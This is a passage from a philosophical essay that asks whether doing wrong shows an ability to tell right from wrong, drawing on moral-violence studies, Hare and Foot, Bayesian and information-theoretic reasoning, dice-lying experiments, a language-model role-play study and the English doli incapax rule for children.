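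These are good reasons to expect that most kind people half-know they are being kind. They don't rule out Arpaly's student, who might go on for years explaining his generosity as a lapse. And if Holton is right about Huck, it is hard to say how Huck has classified what he does. He was brought up to think it wrong, his feelings for Jim suggest it is right, and he hasn't settled on either view. He has certainly engaged in moral sorting, but a report of his conscience would leave out his feelings for Jim, which are correct.

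### Violence that feels right to the person who does it

Fiske and Rai (2014) argue in *Why are people violent?* that most violence is morally motivated, which would make persecutors and Nazis typical of violent people in this respect. Their examples include revenge, corporal punishment, honour killing, violent initiations and genocide. They claim that people feel, at the moment of acting, that the victim ought to suffer or die, not only that they justify themselves afterwards. Fiske and Rai also think that most violence is immoral, so if they are right, a great many people are acting on mistaken consciences.

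How much violence this covers depends on what counts as moral. In The Marshall Project's *Can violence be virtuous* (2015), an interview about Fiske and Rai's book, morality "comes down to" making relationships right by the standards of one's culture. The interviewer mentions their finding that more than half of urban homicides arise from feuds. A young man who shoots a rival for insulting him is certainly trying to put what he sees as a relationship right. He may feel that the rival deserves to die, or only that he will look weak if he does nothing. Fiske and Rai include the feeling that violence is "necessary" along with the feeling that it is legitimate, but people can feel that something is necessary, such as dental treatment, without having any moral view of it.

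Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, tested one consequence of the theory. Thinking of a victim as having less of a mind should make it easier for people to hurt him for gain, but not to hurt him when they do it because they think he deserves it, since only someone who can think, feel and understand can deserve punishment.

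In the first experiment, 187 people said how much they approved of certain harms and then rated the victims' capacities to plan, suffer, love and hate. Some participants considered sweatshop labour and experiments on animals, which benefit people who have no particular wish to hurt the victims. The less mental capacity these participants saw in the victims, the more they approved of the harm (a correlation of −0.39). Among those who considered the execution of murderers and the killing of enemy soldiers, approval was almost unrelated to perceived mental capacity (a correlation of −0.01).

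A second experiment, with 101 people, used drone strikes in both conditions. When the question concerned Iraqi civilians who would die as a side effect, participants who saw less humanity in the civilians approved more of the strikes, with a correlation of −0.34. When it concerned ISIS terrorists, the correlation was 0.11, which is too small to distinguish from chance in a group of that size.

For the third experiment, the researchers asked 363 people to imagine that they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb. Some would receive two million dollars for doing it. Others learned that the stranger recruited poor young women into prostitution. The stranger was either just "a man", or John, who was 29, ambitious, imaginative, high-strung and insecure. Average willingness to break the thumb was as follows:

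| Reason for breaking the thumb | "A man" | John |
|---|---|---|
| Two million dollars | 4.64 | 3.90 |
| He recruits women into prostitution | 4.04 | 4.13 |

So describing the stranger in more human terms protected him from people who wanted money but not from people who wanted to punish him. But a direct test of whether the description mattered more in one case than in the other was less clear. Its p-value was 0.086, which means that if there were no difference, chance would produce one at least this large about 9% of the time, and researchers usually want less than 5%.

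Rai and colleagues ran two further experiments to test the reverse, whether imagining hurting someone changes how human he seems. People who imagined hurting a stranger for money then rated him as less human, but people who imagined hurting him for his immoral behaviour did not. When the stranger seemed severely lacking in human qualities, people who imagined punishing him rated him as more human. FORRT's register of replications lists one successful replication of the main finding, by Holzmeister and colleagues, in its entry *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*. Success was far from certain, since only 54% of the studies they repeated in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2024) gave the same result.

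None of the participants actually hurt anyone, and the researchers supplied the victims' misdeeds. The experiments make it plausible that someone could want to hurt a person because of a moral judgement about him, while fully recognising that he has a mind, but they don't show how many real attackers are like this. Some of the judgements may also have been correct, since killing an enemy soldier may sometimes be right. Where Fiske and Rai's account fits a violent act, the attacker has made a moral categorisation, which may be mistaken.

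### How mistaken a moral judgement can be

If a person's moral views are bizarre enough, we may wonder whether they are moral views at all. This matters for the universal claim because far more wrongdoers have made moral judgements if any sincere belief about what one must do counts as a moral judgement.

The philosopher R. M. Hare set very wide limits on what someone can call "good" and still be making a moral judgement. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), he imagines a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals with a grammar book that gives their word for "good". The missionary uses the word for people who are meek and gentle, while the cannibals use it for people who are bold and burly and collect a lot of scalps. Hare thinks they clearly disagree, because both use the word to commend people and to guide conduct. If the word only described people, they would just mean different things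 by it, as two people might by "bank".

In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare required that anyone who makes a moral judgement be willing to apply it to everyone in the same position, including himself. He admitted that a fanatical Nazi could meet this condition by sincerely accepting that he should die if he turned out to be Jewish. Few Nazis would have accepted that, so Himmler is less likely to meet the condition than it first appears.

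Philippa Foot thought that this kind of view left out what moral judgements are about. In "Moral Beliefs" (1958), she considers someone who says that clasping one's hands three times in an hour is a good action. Without some further explanation, we can't understand this as a moral belief, however firmly the speaker holds it. Foot compares it to pride. A man can't be proud of the sky unless he has some special belief about it, such as that he saved it from falling. She thinks that moral beliefs must likewise have some connection with human good and harm. If the hand-clasper believed that his habit kept the plague away, we would understand why he called it good.

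Hare's story doesn't refute Foot's claim, because the missionary can easily see why the islanders admire boldness and skill in battle, which might well protect them from their neighbours. To test the claim, the story would need islanders who used the word only for hand-claspers and could say nothing about why hand-clasping mattered. The missionary would then probably decide that the grammar book was wrong about the word. Hare might answer that if the islanders taught their children to clasp their hands, felt guilty when they forgot, and shunned people who refused, this would look a good deal like morality. But it might also look like a taboo or a superstition, and it isn't obvious that there is a fact about which of these it is.

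In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons took Hare's idea further in a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. They were arguing against a theory that a moral word refers to whatever property regulates how people use it, much as "water" refers to H₂O because that is what people have been calling water. Suppose that on Earth, the consequences of actions regulate how we use "right". On Moral Twin Earth, people are a little more prone to guilt and a little less prone to sympathy, and certain duties regulate how they use the word instead. Like us, they use it to praise, blame and decide how to act.

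A doctor could save five patients by killing one. Suppose people on Earth say this would be right and people on Moral Twin Earth say it would be wrong. According to the theory, they aren't disagreeing, because "right" refers to a different property on each planet. Horgan and Timmons think the two groups plainly do disagree, and that the theory is therefore false. If so, and if there is a correct answer, then the people on one planet are wrong about the doctor and about every other case where the two standards conflict, even though their moral judgements are sincere and consistent.

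Janice Dowell objected in 2016 that our impressions of what words mean on Moral Twin Earth are weak evidence, because we don't speak its language. Her objection matters more for the theory of meaning than for our question. People on Earth also disagree about cases like the doctor's, and few of us conclude that the other side isn't making moral judgements.

Moral Twin Earth also doesn't show that there are no limits. Its inhabitants care about promises, loyalty and harm, as we do, and disagree with us only about which should take priority. Psychological work on moral motives also suggests that there are limits. Rai and Fiske (2011) predict that people may see any action as morally correct, including violence, but their theory also includes four universal motives, among them respect for rank, equal treatment, and reward in proportion to merit. A father who beats his son for insolence is relying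 on an idea of rank that most people can follow, even if they think the beating is cruel. So on this theory people can morally approve of almost any act, but only for a fairly small range of reasons, which is close to what Foot required.

### Sorting acts correctly

The persecutor easily meets Foot's condition, since he believes heretics lead others to eternal suffering. Edwards and Himmler probably meet it too. Discernment takes much more, which is why Himma required moral agents to get the paradigm cases right.

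Even a long run of correct answers may not show that an agent can tell right from wrong. Arpaly imagines an extremist called Ron, who believes that it is wrong to kill Jews but not generally wrong to kill other people. He would like to kill Tamara, who is Jewish, but refrains because he believes it would be wrong. Ron has classified this act correctly and acted on his judgement. If we asked him about a hundred possible murders of Jewish people, he would get every one right. But he is responding to the victims' ethnicity, which has nothing to do with why murder is wrong, and he would start to give wrong answers if the victims were not Jewish.

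Other people judge many moral matters well but one badly. Hans Miklas, a character created by the novelist Klaus Mann, joins the Nazi party partly because he hates corruption and social injustice. He is also too ready to believe its antisemitic propaganda. When the party comes to power, it rewards him for his long membership, but he sees that injustice and corruption have grown worse. He denounces the regime in public, knowing that this will destroy him. His ability to recognise injustice had helped to keep him in the party for years.

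## What one wrong act shows and what a pattern shows

We know what Ron and Hans Miklas believe because writers invented them and told us. With real people, an observer often has little evidence of their beliefs except what they did. According to the evidence claim, learning that an agent did wrong should raise the probability that the agent can tell right from wrong. Whether it does depends on which kinds of agents do that kind of wrong, and how often.

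### One stolen apple

In a hypothetical village of 200 people, 100 can tell right from wrong and 100 cannot. One week, 10% of the first group and 30% of the second steal apples from an orchard, which makes 10 thieves who can tell right from wrong and 30 who cannot. If all we know about a villager is that she stole apples that week, the chance that she can tell right from wrong is 25%, down from 50% before we knew about the theft.

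Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the same answer for any set of numbers. With D for discernment, as before, and W for the particular wrong act, it is:

P(D | W) = P(W | D) × P(D) / [P(W | D) × P(D) + P(W | not D) × P(not D)]

For the village, this is (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25. The numerator is the share of villagers who have discernment and steal, and the denominator is the share who steal.

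By the rule, a wrong act raises the probability of discernment only if people with discernment do it more often than people without. The numbers in the apple example are invented, but there is reason to expect that people with discernment also commit most real wrongs less often, because they sometimes avoid an act for being wrong, a reason that people without discernment lack. By the same rule, leaving the apples alone is weak evidence of discernment, since 90 of the 160 villagers who did so, or 56%, can tell right from wrong.

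Suppose we also count the village's 800 trees, which can't tell right from wrong and don't steal. If we pick one of the thousand villagers and trees at random, the chance that it has discernment is 10%. Learning that it stole apples raises the chance to 25%. The theft is therefore evidence for discernment if we didn't know whether we had picked a person or a tree, but evidence against it if we already knew we had picked a person. The evidence claim may appeal to people partly because a thief looks like a moral agent compared with a storm or a tree, although anyone else in the village does too.

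One theft also matters much less when we already know a good deal about the thief. If 98% of the adults in a town can tell right from wrong, and the two groups steal at the same rates as before, an adult who steals still has about a 94% chance of being able to tell right from wrong. This is why people who read about a careless driver rarely wonder whether he has a conscience.

Some wrong acts do make it more likely that the agent can tell right from wrong. If we learn that an unknown person has forged a will, we should become more confident that they have this ability, because forging a will takes an adult's understanding, and most adults can tell right from wrong, whether or not they use that ability. But learning that the person had written a genuine will would make us more confident for the same reason.

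Several wrong acts may not settle whether an agent can tell right from wrong, because the acts are rarely independent. In the original village, a second theft would lower the chance of discernment from 25% to 10%, and a third to under 4%, if each theft were independent of the last once we know whether the thief has discernment. But a woman who loves apples and lives beside the orchard may steal some every Saturday, and by the fifth Saturday her thefts only confirm that she loves apples. To find out whether right and wrong make any difference to her, we need to know what she does when the wrong option isn't the one that gets her apples.

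### Twenty choices in a row

Suppose an agent faces 20 choices, each between a right option and a wrong one, and picks the wrong one every time. An agent who decided each choice by tossing a fair coin would do this with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million.

This is the probability of such a run if the agent was tossing a coin, not the probability that the agent was tossing one. If a million people each tossed a coin 20 times, we would expect about one of them to produce such a run, and it would be a mistake to pick that person out afterwards and conclude that they can tell right from wrong. The run may also have a simpler explanation. If the wrong option was always on the left, the agent may just prefer the left. A careful tester would decide at random where to put the wrong option and would choose the agent before seeing the results.

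If the run survives these precautions, the agent's choices must depend on something that goes with the wrongness of the options. Mutual information, a measure from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, puts a number on this kind of dependence. It is the amount by which learning one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. Let R be the side on which the right option lies, and C the side the agent chooses. Then:

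I(R; C) = H(R) − H(R | C)

H(R) is our uncertainty, before we see the agent choose, about which side the right option is on. H(R | C) is the average uncertainty that remains after we see the choice. If the right option has probability p of being on one side, the uncertainty is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). When the two sides are equally likely, this is 1 bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

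If the agent always chooses rightly, seeing its choice tells us where the right option is. No uncertainty remains, so the choice carries 1 bit. If the agent always chooses wrongly, we can work out where the right option is just as easily, because it is always on the other side. That choice carries 1 bit too. A coin-tosser's choice leaves us as uncertain as before and carries nothing. Agents in between carry the following amounts, assuming that they are equally accurate on both sides:

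| Share of choices that are right | Information per choice |
|---|---|
| 100% or 0% | 1 bit |
| 90% or 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 75% or 25% | 0.19 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits |

An agent that always chooses wrongly therefore tracks right and wrong as closely as a saint does. A compass that always points south is as good for finding north as an ordinary one, but only if the traveller knows that it points south. The agent may be like the vandal, who correctly identifies the wrong option and picks it because it is wrong. Or it may be like the man who counts mercy as shameful and revenge as honourable, and pick the wrong option because it believes that option is right. The two could make the same 20 choices, although only the vandal can tell right from wrong.

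### Choosing what hurts

A more serious objection to inferring discernment from such a run is that the wrong option in all 20 choices may have been the one that hurt somebody, and the agent may like to see people in pain. Its choices would then carry one full bit about which option was wrong, although it had never considered the question. Pain would be a stand-in for wrongness, something that happened to go with it in the cases we looked at.

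An imperfect stand-in for wrongness can still mislead us. If the painful option is the wrong one in 90% of choices, an agent who always picks the painful option will choose wrongly 90% of the time. According to the table, its choices carry about half a bit of information about right and wrong, far more than a coin-tosser's, even though the agent has no idea of morality.

To separate pain from wrongness, we need cases in which they come apart:

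| | Somebody suffers pain | Nobody suffers pain |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Kicking a sleeping man for fun | Selling a friend's secret to a stranger, without her ever finding out |
| Not wrong | Performing an operation that the patient needs and has agreed to, though the recovery will hurt | Returning a lost umbrella |

If an agent kicks the man instead of returning the umbrella, we learn little about why, because the kick is both wrong and painful. We learn more if the agent must choose between performing the operation, which is painful but not wrong, and selling the secret, which is wrong but not painful. An agent drawn to causing pain will operate, and one drawn to wrongdoing will sell the secret.

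If the agent sells the secret every time, pain isn't what attracts it. But the patient agreed to the operation and the friend didn't agree to the sale, so the agent may be drawn to doing things to people without their consent. We could test this by adding a case in which a father gives his screaming toddler the medicine she needs. She objects, but he does nothing wrong. If the agent isn't drawn to this act either, it may be drawn to whatever its neighbours condemn. To test that, we would need cases in which the neighbours are mistaken, as Huck's were about helping Jim.

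No finite set of choices rules out every stand-in, because we can always think of another. But we can't rule them all out for our friends either, and we don't usually doubt that our friends can tell right from wrong. We have seen them act in varied situations, many of which they hadn't faced before. Someone who keeps getting unfamiliar cases right, with different victims and different kinds of wrong, probably isn't relying on a rule as narrow as Ron's.

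It is also unclear how closely a stand-in for wrongness can match it and still be only a stand-in. An agent that responded to pain, consent, promises and fairness, and gave each about the weight it deserves, would be responding to most of what makes acts wrong. Arpaly holds that people can respond to moral reasons without recognising them as moral, and on her view this agent may have little left to learn. Himma would still ask whether it had the concept of an obligation. They disagree about what discernment is, so more tests of the same kind wouldn't settle the matter.

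### Why ordinary wrongdoers leave a weaker trace

Hardly anybody chooses the wrong option 20 times in a row when the right one would serve them equally well. The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to expect this in *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015). He argues that treating people well requires more than benefiting them in the circumstances that happen to hold. An honest friend tells you the truth and would have done so even if a lie had been more convenient. A friend who is truthful only because lying happens not to benefit her this week is not honest, even though what she tells you is true.

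Pettit finds no matching requirement for treating people badly. A man who lies to you for money has wronged you, even if he would gladly have told you the truth for the same money. Evildoers usually do wrong because doing right would get in the way of some goal, not because they pursue badness robustly, in whatever form their circumstances allow.

Suppose a used-car dealer tells every customer that the car is sound, but only half of his cars are, so he lies half the time. Because he says the same thing in every case, his answers carry no information about which answer would be honest. If a competitor with the same mix of cars told the truth about every one, his answers would carry one bit of information per customer. The dealer's answers would carry just as much if he lied about every car, but he would then have to tell customers that his good cars were wrecks, which would lose him sales.

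Some wrongdoers are more persistent. A jealous man may follow his former wife from town to town, finding a new way to frighten her whenever she blocks an old one. He pursues her fear robustly, but he might be just as eager if frightening her were permissible. The vandal is unusual because he would lose interest if his act were permissible. Pettit's argument shows that we shouldn't expect a typical wrongdoer to be a vandal, but not that there are no vandals.

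A person's wrongs alone will rarely form the kind of pattern that would be strong evidence that they can tell right from wrong. It is more informative to compare how the same people act when they can get something only by lying and when they can get it honestly.

### Rolling a die in private

Economists have made a similar comparison with dice. In *Lies in disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2013) asked students in Zurich to roll a die in private and type in the result. Students who reported a number from 1 to 5 received that many Swiss francs, and those who reported a 6 received nothing. Only the first roll counted, but the researchers encouraged everyone to roll again to check that the die was fair, so nobody could identify a liar by looking at the die afterwards.

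If all 389 students in the main condition had told the truth, about 16.7% would have claimed each amount. They actually claimed these amounts:

| Francs claimed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of students | 6.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 27.2% | 35.0% |

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi assume that nobody lies to earn nothing, so the 6.4% of students who claimed nothing were honest. A roll of 6 paid nothing, and honest people roll a 6 only one time in six, which suggests that about 39% of the students would have told the truth whatever they rolled. The share who claimed 5 francs was 18.3 percentage points higher than if everyone had been honest. Some students who were prepared to lie for 5 francs rolled a 5 and didn't have to, and allowing for them gives an estimate of at most 22% who would always claim 5. Far more than a sixth of the students claimed 4 francs,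 so others lied without claiming the most they could.

These are facts about the group. About 48% of the students who claimed 5 francs had probably rolled a 5, so a claim of 5 is poor evidence that a particular student lied, and even poorer evidence of whether he knew that lying was wrong.

We can learn more about an individual from repeated claims. By accident, 111 students took part twice. The share who claimed 4 or 5 francs rose from 52% the first time to 77% the second. But 25 students claimed 3 francs or less the second time. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi found that these students' first claims were spread almost evenly, as they would be if the students had told the truth both times.

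*Beyond attention* describes an experiment in which each participant rolled a die 25 times, with a 50% chance of winning a pound on each roll. An honest participant had only about a 1 in 490 chance of winning 20 or more rolls, so a claim to have done so would be suspicious. The researchers found that methylphenidate, a drug that doctors prescribe for attention disorders, made healthy adults less dishonest. The drug probably didn't teach anyone that lying is wrong. It more likely affected how people used what they already knew, and it would have been a mistake to conclude from the extra lies of participants who didn't take it that they were worse at telling right from wrong.

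Studies elsewhere have found results similar to those in Zurich. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this type, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If the lowest report paid nothing and the highest paid a dollar, people would average 50 cents if they were all honest and a dollar if they all claimed the most they could. On this scale, the actual average was 62 cents. People remained reluctant to lie when the stakes were 500 times higher. In studies where they reported repeatedly, they claimed somewhat less, unlike the students in Zurich.

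### Being honest and looking honest

The students who gave up money might have been responding to the wrongness of lying, but they might also have thought it greedy to take the full 5 francs.

To test whether modesty explained the restraint in their main experiment, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi removed the die and told 34 students to choose a payment between 0 and 5 francs. These students could get the same money without lying, and 85% of them took 5 francs. The other five took less, so modesty may explain a little of the restraint in the main experiment, but it can't explain most of it.

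A dislike of lying is harder to separate from a dislike of looking like a liar. A student who rolls a 2 and claims 4 francs has lied, but he has claimed one franc less than he could have. Perhaps he feels less guilty about a smaller lie, or thinks 4 looks less suspicious than 5.

The number of people who claimed 4 francs counts against the simplest account based on guilt. If everyone were willing to add up to 2 francs to the true amount, but no more, those who rolled a 2 would claim 4. But those who rolled a 4 would claim 5, so no more than a sixth of people would claim 4. The actual share was 27%, so some people must prefer 4 to 5 even when they are lying. Claiming 4 was also a good way to disguise a lie. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi asked 41 newcomers to guess what others had claimed, and 25 of them did not expect too many 4s.

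However, it isn't clear whom the students wanted to deceive. In another version, they took their winnings from an envelope of coins and dropped the rest into a box by the door, so that nobody could find out how much each had taken. About 33% took all 5 francs, compared with 29% when the experimenter could check. This difference is small enough to be due to chance. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi suggest that partial liars want to keep thinking of themselves as fairly honest. Such people would need some idea that dishonesty is bad, or at least that they wouldn't like to be dishonest.

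Abeler and colleagues ran further experiments, with more than 1,600 participants, to decide between explanations. In one, people drew from an urn in private and reported whether they had drawn the outcome that paid more. When the chance of drawing it rose from 10% to 60%, the share of people who lied about drawing it rose by almost 30 percentage points. The lie and the payment were the same, but a false claim was easier to believe when most people could make it truthfully. A person who cared only about not lying would have had no reason to behave differently.

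In another experiment, a computer made the draw so that the researchers could see the true result, and people lied less. But Abeler and colleagues found that a wish for a reputation for honesty couldn't explain the results by itself either, since it would often lead everybody to make the same report, which never happens. Only two of the explanations they considered fitted the data, and both combined a wish to be honest with a wish to look honest.

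Later work mostly agrees that looking honest matters. *Observability and lying* (2021) reports that people cheat less when the experimenter can see what they drew, but that making their reports more anonymous has no effect on average, which fits the result with the envelopes. *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie* (Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel, 2018) found more partial lies when the experimenter couldn't see the draw. This makes sense if people tell partial lies to look honest, since that can't work when the experimenter knows the truth. *Signaling motives in lying games* (Fries, 2024) presents a model in which people dislike being suspected of lying and some lies carry more stigma than others, which can also account for partial lies.

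How honestly people act also depends on who is watching. *When and why does observability increase honesty?* (2025) describes experiments in which being observed made people more honest when the observers could gossip about them to someone they would deal with later. In *Observability, Honesty, and the Social Image Costs of Lying*, Bosch-Rosa, Nosenzo and Neyse (2025) gave participants in a German household survey two tasks, one of which made lying easier to observe. Men, and people who were living in East Germany in 1989, showed a stronger aversion to lying when it could be observed. The participants in these studies could presumably tell right from wrong whether or not anyone was watching.

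Like the teenager who burns a flag, a person who disguises a lie to protect his reputation need only know what others disapprove of. Partial cheating is good evidence that someone knows a rule exists but weaker evidence that he accepts it, although the results of Abeler and colleagues suggest that many people do.

Some cheats seem to look for a less bad way to break a rule. Discover Magazine's *The Many Kinds of Dishonesty* describes a study in which Pascual-Ezama and colleagues could tell whether people had used a website to roll a die and what they had rolled. About 40% were fully honest. About 15% never visited the site and made up a number. Others rolled until they got a number they liked and then reported it accurately. Lying would have been quicker, so these people apparently minded saying something false more than they minded breaking the instructions. They must have thought some dishonest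 acts were worse than others, even if that view suited them. The people who made up a number may have thought all these acts were equally wrong, or not wrong at all.

### Guessing a character's morals from its actions

In all these experiments, researchers can only estimate what the participants value. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule chose the characters' values in advance. They had a language model, Llama 3.1-8B, play characters in a text adventure, and gave each character one of the nine moral "alignments" from Dungeons & Dragons, which combine good, neutral or evil with lawful, neutral or chaotic. Each character also had one of four motives, such as wealth or speed. A second program, which was not given the alignments, then predicted them from what the characters did.

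It identified 43.0% of evil characters and 30.5% of good ones, averaged over the three alignments of each kind. At first sight, this suggests that bad conduct reveals more about an agent's morals than good conduct does. Starace and Soule reasonably explain the gap by arguing that a character might help a stranger out of kindness, obedience or calculation, whereas betrayal has fewer possible motives.

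The program had to choose among all nine alignments, however, so random guessing would have been right 11.1% of the time, and mistaking a lawful evil character for a chaotic evil one counted as an error. The advantage for evil also came mainly from chaotic evil characters. The program identified 59.4% of them, but only 28.0% of neutral evil characters. It was much better at identifying what characters wanted than what they thought was right. Its guesses recovered 1.95 of a possible 2 bits of mutual information about motives, but only 0.52 of a possible 3.17 bits about alignment.

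The "evil" characters didn't always behave badly either. In one of Starace and Soule's examples, a warden offers a chaotic evil character power over helpless prisoners, and the character reports him to higher authorities. This choice scored 0.9 out of 1 for fitting the character's profile. Llama's makers had trained it to avoid harmful behaviour, and Starace and Soule accept that the program may have learned to recognise the awkward way such a model plays a villain. When they tried the program on characters played by three other models, it correctly identified 11% to 22% of alignments, which is close to guessing.

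Even a much better result would not have supported the evidence claim. The same model played the saints and the villains, so whatever ability it had to tell good from evil was the same in both. Similarly, an actor who plays Iago on Friday and Desdemona on Saturday keeps whatever grasp of morality he has, so a critic who can always tell which part he is playing learns nothing from that about whether he understands morality.

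## How courts infer a child's knowledge of wrong

A court that tries a child has to work out what the child understood at the time of the act, often months or years later. For centuries, English courts presumed that a child below a certain age did not know the act was seriously wrong, unless the prosecution proved that this particular child did. This presumption was called *doli incapax*, Latin for "incapable of crime".

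In *R v JTB* (2009), a House of Lords case, Lord Phillips sets out the rule as the seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale described it. Hale thought young children lacked the discretion to "discern between good and evil". No court could convict a child under seven, whatever the evidence. Between seven and fourteen, the prosecution could try to overturn the presumption that the child lacked this discretion, and Hale wanted stronger evidence against a child under twelve. Parliament raised the lower age to eight in 1933 and to ten in 1963.

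The law assumed that everybody aged fourteen or over could tell good from evil. Hale defended this assumption mainly on grounds of public safety rather than how children develop. He said that people between fourteen and twenty-one committed murders, burglaries and thefts every day, and that nobody's life or property would be safe if they escaped punishment because of their age.

### Malice makes up for age

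William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries* were the standard account of English law for generations, wrote in 1769 that a child's capacity for guilt depended less on "years and days" than on the strength of his understanding and judgement. One boy of eleven might be as cunning as another of fourteen. The maxim for such cases was *malitia supplet aetatem*, or "malice makes up for age". *Prosecuting Child Offenders* (Crofts, 2018) explains that nineteenth-century judges who asked about a child's "malicious intent" wanted to know whether he knew he was doing wrong. A child could have malice in this sense without being spiteful.

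Blackstone's examples include two boys, aged ten and nine, who had each killed a companion. Courts condemned both to death because one had hidden himself and the other had hidden the body, and the ten-year-old was hanged. Blackstone thought the hiding showed consciousness of guilt and an ability to tell good from evil.

Even these courts did not rely on the killing alone. But both boys hid something after the killing, whereas Hale's test was whether a child could tell good from evil when he committed the offence. A boy who hits a playmate with a stone during a quarrel may not think about right and wrong until he sees that the other boy is dead. If he then drags the body into a ditch, he shows only what he understood after the blow.

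### The rule that the act is not enough

In 1845, a ten-year-old boy stood trial for setting fire to a haystack. Mr Justice Erle told the jury that they could not infer guilty knowledge from the act alone, and this became an established rule. In 1918, another judge told a jury that they could convict a boy only if he had known that his act was "gravely wrong, seriously wrong".

Courts sometimes applied the rule very strictly. In a 1981 case, two boys aged 13 and 11 broke into a school, stole things and emptied 12 tubes of duplicating ink around it. The magistrates convicted them because ordinary boys of that age would have known they were doing wrong. The Divisional Court, which heard appeals from magistrates, quashed the convictions because nobody had shown that these two had the understanding of ordinary boys. It later quashed the conviction of an 11-year-old who had thrown bricks at a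 police vehicle and run away, because he might have run away thinking only that he had been naughty. Lord Justice Bingham agreed with great reluctance and said that the presumption could lead to results "inconsistent with common sense".

The rule faced its most serious challenge in *C v DPP*. Police saw a 12-year-old from Liverpool holding the handlebars of a motorcycle while another boy tried to force the lock with a crowbar. Both boys ran, but the police caught the 12-year-old. The magistrates inferred from these facts that he knew he had done something seriously wrong. When he appealed in 1994, the Divisional Court upheld his conviction and ruled that the presumption was no longer part of English law.

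Mr Justice Laws thought that compulsory schooling had made the presumption outdated. He found it unreal that a court had to acquit a child of obvious dishonesty, or even grave violence, unless the prosecution brought separate evidence that he understood how wrong it was. He also pointed out that the law requires no such understanding of adults, even those who think their crimes justified. A persecutor, for example, could not escape conviction for an unlawful killing by proving that he thought it was his duty.

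*Presumption no longer English law* (Tan, 1994) reports another of the court's objections. Some earlier cases suggested that the prosecution could succeed by showing that a child had normal mental capacity for his age. The court called this bizarre, because it would mean the law presumed every child under 14 to be below normal. Crofts argues instead that if the law supposes that children of this age generally do not understand that their crimes are wrong, proof that a child is normal should confirm that he did not understand.

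The presumption need not be a claim about what most children know, as both arguments assume. Courts presume that every defendant is innocent without predicting that most are. Similarly, they could require proof that a 12-year-old knew his act was wrong even if they thought most 12-year-olds would know. Evidence that a boy is normal would then help the prosecution only to the extent that normal boys his age understand the kind of thing he did. This answer is less convincing when judges defend the presumption by saying children are too immature to know right from wrong, because even much younger children show some moral knowledge in experiments.

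The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, restored the presumption in March 1995. According to The Independent's *Children under 14 not capable of crime* (1995), Lord Lowry said the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the child knew his act was wrong and not merely naughty. Proving the act was not enough, "however horrifying or obviously wrong that act might be".

In a passage that the Queen's Bench Division's *L. (A Minor) v DPP* (1996) quotes, Lord Lowry says that guilty knowledge is generally easier to prove when the act is more obviously wrong. So the rule allows the act to count as evidence, but the prosecution needs other evidence too. That is sensible if, as with the stolen apples, what we can infer from a wrong act depends on how often children with and without discernment do the same thing. A court that knows only that a boy held some handlebars has little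 idea how often either group would do that.

In 2003, two Australian judges suggested that some acts are so serious that proof of the act could be enough to prove the child knew it was wrong. Crofts warns that this invites adults to assume that a child sees what they see. He thinks a child's understanding of a wrong depends on whether the child has met the rule against it in their own life, and not simply on how terrible the wrong is. Most children own things and know what it is like to lose them, so they may understand theft early. They have less experience of relying on documents, so a child who copies his mother's signature onto a school letter may not see why a signature matters. An English judge said in 1981 that it might take considerable evidence to show that children of 10 to 14 knew forgery was wrong.

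### Glanville Williams and the end of the presumption in England

Lord Lowry had restored the presumption but thought it was time to re-examine it, and three of the other judges urged Parliament to do so. One reason was an objection that the legal scholar Glanville Williams had made in 1954. Under the presumption, he wrote, "the more warped the child's moral standards, the safer he is" from correctional treatment. A court can convict a boy from a loving home who steals a bicycle, because he knows that stealing is wrong. But it has to acquit a boy who may not know this because his father taught him to steal, and that boy may well steal again.

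Williams was writing about a juvenile system that rarely sent children to prison. He thought the presumption, which had once saved children from the gallows, now only kept them from probation officers, foster-parents and approved schools, which might have done them good. Lord Lowry answered that the presumption was meant to spare children who did not bear moral responsibility, though he admitted this answer was not entirely satisfying.

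Williams's objection is good if conviction is the only way to get help for the child, but it is much weaker if a court can arrange care or teaching without convicting him. It also doesn't support the claim that doing wrong shows that a child can tell right from wrong, because it makes sense only if some children commit offences without knowing that they are wrong. Of these children, JoJo at twelve would be the most warped and the hardest to convict.

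The killing of two-year-old James Bulger by two ten-year-olds in 1993 increased public criticism of the presumption, although the court convicted both boys. In 1997, the new Labour government considered either abolishing the presumption or making children prove that they had not known their acts were seriously wrong. Parliament chose abolition. Crime Jottings' *Doli incapax strict requirements of the test* (2019) gives the date as 30 September 1998 and notes that the change did not apply to earlier offences. English courts therefore still use the old test when they try adults for things they did as children before that date.

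At first it was unclear whether a child could still escape conviction by proving that he had not known his act was seriously wrong. In *R v JTB*, a boy who had committed serious offences at the age of 12 told the police that he had not thought he was doing wrong. The House of Lords decided in 2009 that such ignorance was no longer a defence. An English court can now convict a ten-year-old without considering whether he knew that his act was seriously wrong, so the conviction is not a finding that he knew.

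### What "seriously wrong" means

Lord Goodhart, whom Crofts quotes, distinguished naughty acts from seriously wrong ones. A small child soon learns not to throw porridge on the floor, and not to make her brother cry by grabbing his favourite toy. But she learns that these are things her parents may punish. On his account, a child knows that an act is seriously wrong only if she understands that a court might punish it.

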